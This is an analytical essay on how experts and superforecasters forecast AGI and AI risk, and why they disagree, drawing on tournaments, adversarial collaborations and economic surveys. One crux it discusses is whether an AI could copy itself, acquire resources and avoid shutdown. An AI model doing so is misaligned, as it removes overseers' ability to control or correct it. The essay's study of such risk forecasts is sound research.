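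Whether AGI needs physical skill depends more on how it is defined. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a sceptical essay, required AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. It relied on the claim that machines could not learn physical skills in time by practising one attempt after another, as people do. They would need a new method of learning from many attempts at once, and the essay gave such a method a 40% chance. One reader replied that people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, so a machine that learned no faster than a person could still meet the 2043 deadline.

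The reader's reply is persuasive about learning time, but it assumes that machines can learn as efficiently as people, and somebody would still have to build the robots. The argument is irrelevant under the forecasting panel's definition, which counts only non-physical work. It matters under OpenAI's charter if "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as plumbing.

### How far to trust a trend

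The essay also used a method that usually favours late dates. It divided the path to AGI into steps, estimated the chance of each step if the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. Its estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%. The method is valid in principle, but the product is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6%, while ten steps with an 80% chance each give nearly 11%. Forecasters may also set the later estimates too low, because they forget that if nine difficult steps have already succeeded, AI is going extremely well and the tenth is more likely to succeed.

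Kokotajlo and his colleagues mostly start from recent trends and ask when AI will reach the required level. This avoids a long list of obstacles but can miss one that has not yet affected the trend. Forecasters who agree about every fact can still reach very different estimates if they weight the methods differently. Suppose the trend implies a 70% chance of AGI by 2035, and the long history of failed predictions implies 10%. A forecaster who gives the trend three-quarters of the weight arrives at 55%, while one who gives it a quarter arrives at 25%.

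Recent results favour giving trends more weight than most experts did. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it did so in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports another underestimate. In late 2025, the median expert on its panel predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

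A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that the previous four leading models had already solved three between them. The leap in overall ability was therefore smaller than the scores implied. Climate experts who expected cheap hydrogen were also misled by trends. The recent record gives sceptics good reason to trust trends in test scores more, but it is weaker evidence of how soon those scores will lead to AI that can do most jobs.

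### Eight weeks of argument between worried experts and sceptics

The 2022 tournament gave people who disagreed about AI good reason to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had changed the other's views much. They say this would be "puzzling" if the participants were ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and faced little risk of embarrassment over distant forecasts. People very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

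Perhaps the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, not whether AGI was achievable.

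The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They and the organisers produced about 250 possible cruxes, and the most promising became forecasting questions.

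Neither group's views moved much. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the public and political response to GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

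One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A single question seldom narrows it by more than that. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if some reassuring event occurred, but she thinks the event only 20% likely. In the more likely case that it doesn't occur, she would raise her estimate only to 29.7%.

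The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about demonstrations of AI seeking power or of new lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which people argue about constantly, would have done little to change either group's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible, since they might learn something, but it could also be conformity.

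The groups hardly differed on feasibility. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant 88%, so a reporter would have been wrong to call the sceptics "AGI sceptics". They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

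The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* can't show whether the worried experts or the superforecasters were biased. One reader suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting continuity, so the worried group might rely on theory without having any innate preference for it. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the worried experts had more reason to be biased. This reader argued that those experts would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% with little to lose. Recruitment was also a problem, because Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and also funds work on AI risk, recommended many of the worried participants.

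Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. New events may change minds more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year, in which superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such an event would be a far smaller disaster than extinction, so the result doesn't mean that the original dispute is over.

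### Different forecasts for the same AI

People who disagree about AI's effects might be imagining different AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, by asking everyone to assume the same AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, said how likely each was, and then forecast the American economy in each case.

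In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The median economist expected annual economic growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s if this happened, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Both figures are far below the 30% that some writers have discussed.

Karger and colleagues then measured how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the spread of economists' growth forecasts for 2030. More than 80% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead concluded that forecasters disagreed mainly about AI, not economics.

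Economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they expected fairly similar growth in every scenario, with medians of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. If two economists accept those medians, but one gives the scenarios chances of 60%, 33% and 7% and the other gives them 17%, 63% and 20%, their overall growth forecasts are 2.3% and 2.6%. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario alone ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

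The economists expected modest growth partly because they thought adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity and personal computers, and that energy, chips and data centres would be in short supply. Slow adoption would limit AGI's effect on the economy but would not make AGI harder to build. Shortages of chips or energy could delay AGI itself, since companies need both to train better models. These economic arguments matter much more if AGI is defined as making $100 billion in profits than if it is defined as passing a test.

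Some apparent disagreement about economics may still have been about AI. The scenarios combined mental work with robotics, and participants who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The forecasts also give rough evidence about the influence of interests. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters differed less from one another than members within each group did. If a stake in AI strongly determined people's forecasts, the AI experts should have stood out more, though Karger and colleagues put company staff and policy researchers in the same group, which could hide a difference.

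### A procedure for one dispute

These studies suggest a way to examine a particular dispute for bias, such as the argument over whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to open-ended research. The organisers would first fix the claim, for example that by the end of 2028 an AI will do month-long research projects as well as good human researchers, as judged by people who don't know who did the work. In a hypothetical case, staff at frontier companies might give "AI researchers by 2028" a 90% chance and sceptics 10%, but give this exact claim 80% and 20%. The gap would shrink from 80 points to 60, so differences over the definition would account for 20 points of the original disagreement.

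Next, the organisers would ask people who know as much as company staff but have less at stake, such as former employees who have sold their shares. If these people also say about 80%, knowledge explains the staff's confidence better than money does. If they say 45%, money or loyalty becomes a plausible explanation. The organisers would also need to compare well-known critics with equally informed researchers who have never taken a public position. Such comparisons may give surprising results. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

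The company staff and the sceptics would then exchange evidence, including failures and unpublished results, and each side would summarise the other's case until the other side accepted the summary. They would then give their new forecasts privately, so that nobody changes their mind just to please the group. Suppose the staff now say 70% and the sceptics 30%.

To find out what the remaining 40-point gap depends on, both sides would name questions that will be settled soon and whose answers would change their forecasts. One might be whether AI agents double their success rate on human-graded research tasks within a year. The staff think this is 71% likely, and would put their main forecast at 80% if it happened and 45% if it didn't. The sceptics think it is 33% likely, and would put theirs at 60% or 15%. Either result would narrow the gap, to 20 points if it happened and 30 if it didn't.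 The organisers should also ask forecasters to explain their numbers, because people can give the same number for incompatible reasons. When the Institute asked about AI companies and data centres in late 2025, some panellists explained high valuations and rapid construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enormous revenue.

The remaining disagreement may come from different priors, from each side overrating its own judgement, or from interests that the earlier comparison missed. Researchers can also check whether the people who changed their views least have the most at stake. If so, bias is more likely, though these people may have chosen their jobs because they already held their views firmly.

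The weakest step in setting interests aside is finding people without a stake. Former employees of AI companies may still have friends there, pensions or grudges. Academics may want grants or a company job, and sceptics have motives of their own. Even superforecasters are not always neutral. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published survey results on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary made superforecasters sound too bullish about AI. Good Judgment may well be right, but it sells superforecasters' predictions. The best available comparison is usually between people with different stakes.

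Such a comparison can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If company staff and campaigners both gain from predicting early dates, their predictions could agree and still be too early. Companies may also refuse to show outsiders the evidence that matters most. Few busy researchers will spend 80 hours arguing with opponents, and those who volunteer are probably more open-minded than those who don't.

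The procedure works best for claims that can be checked soon. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk. If a researcher does well on questions about 2028, that is some reason to trust their forecasts for 2030, but much less reason to trust their forecasts for the second half of the century.
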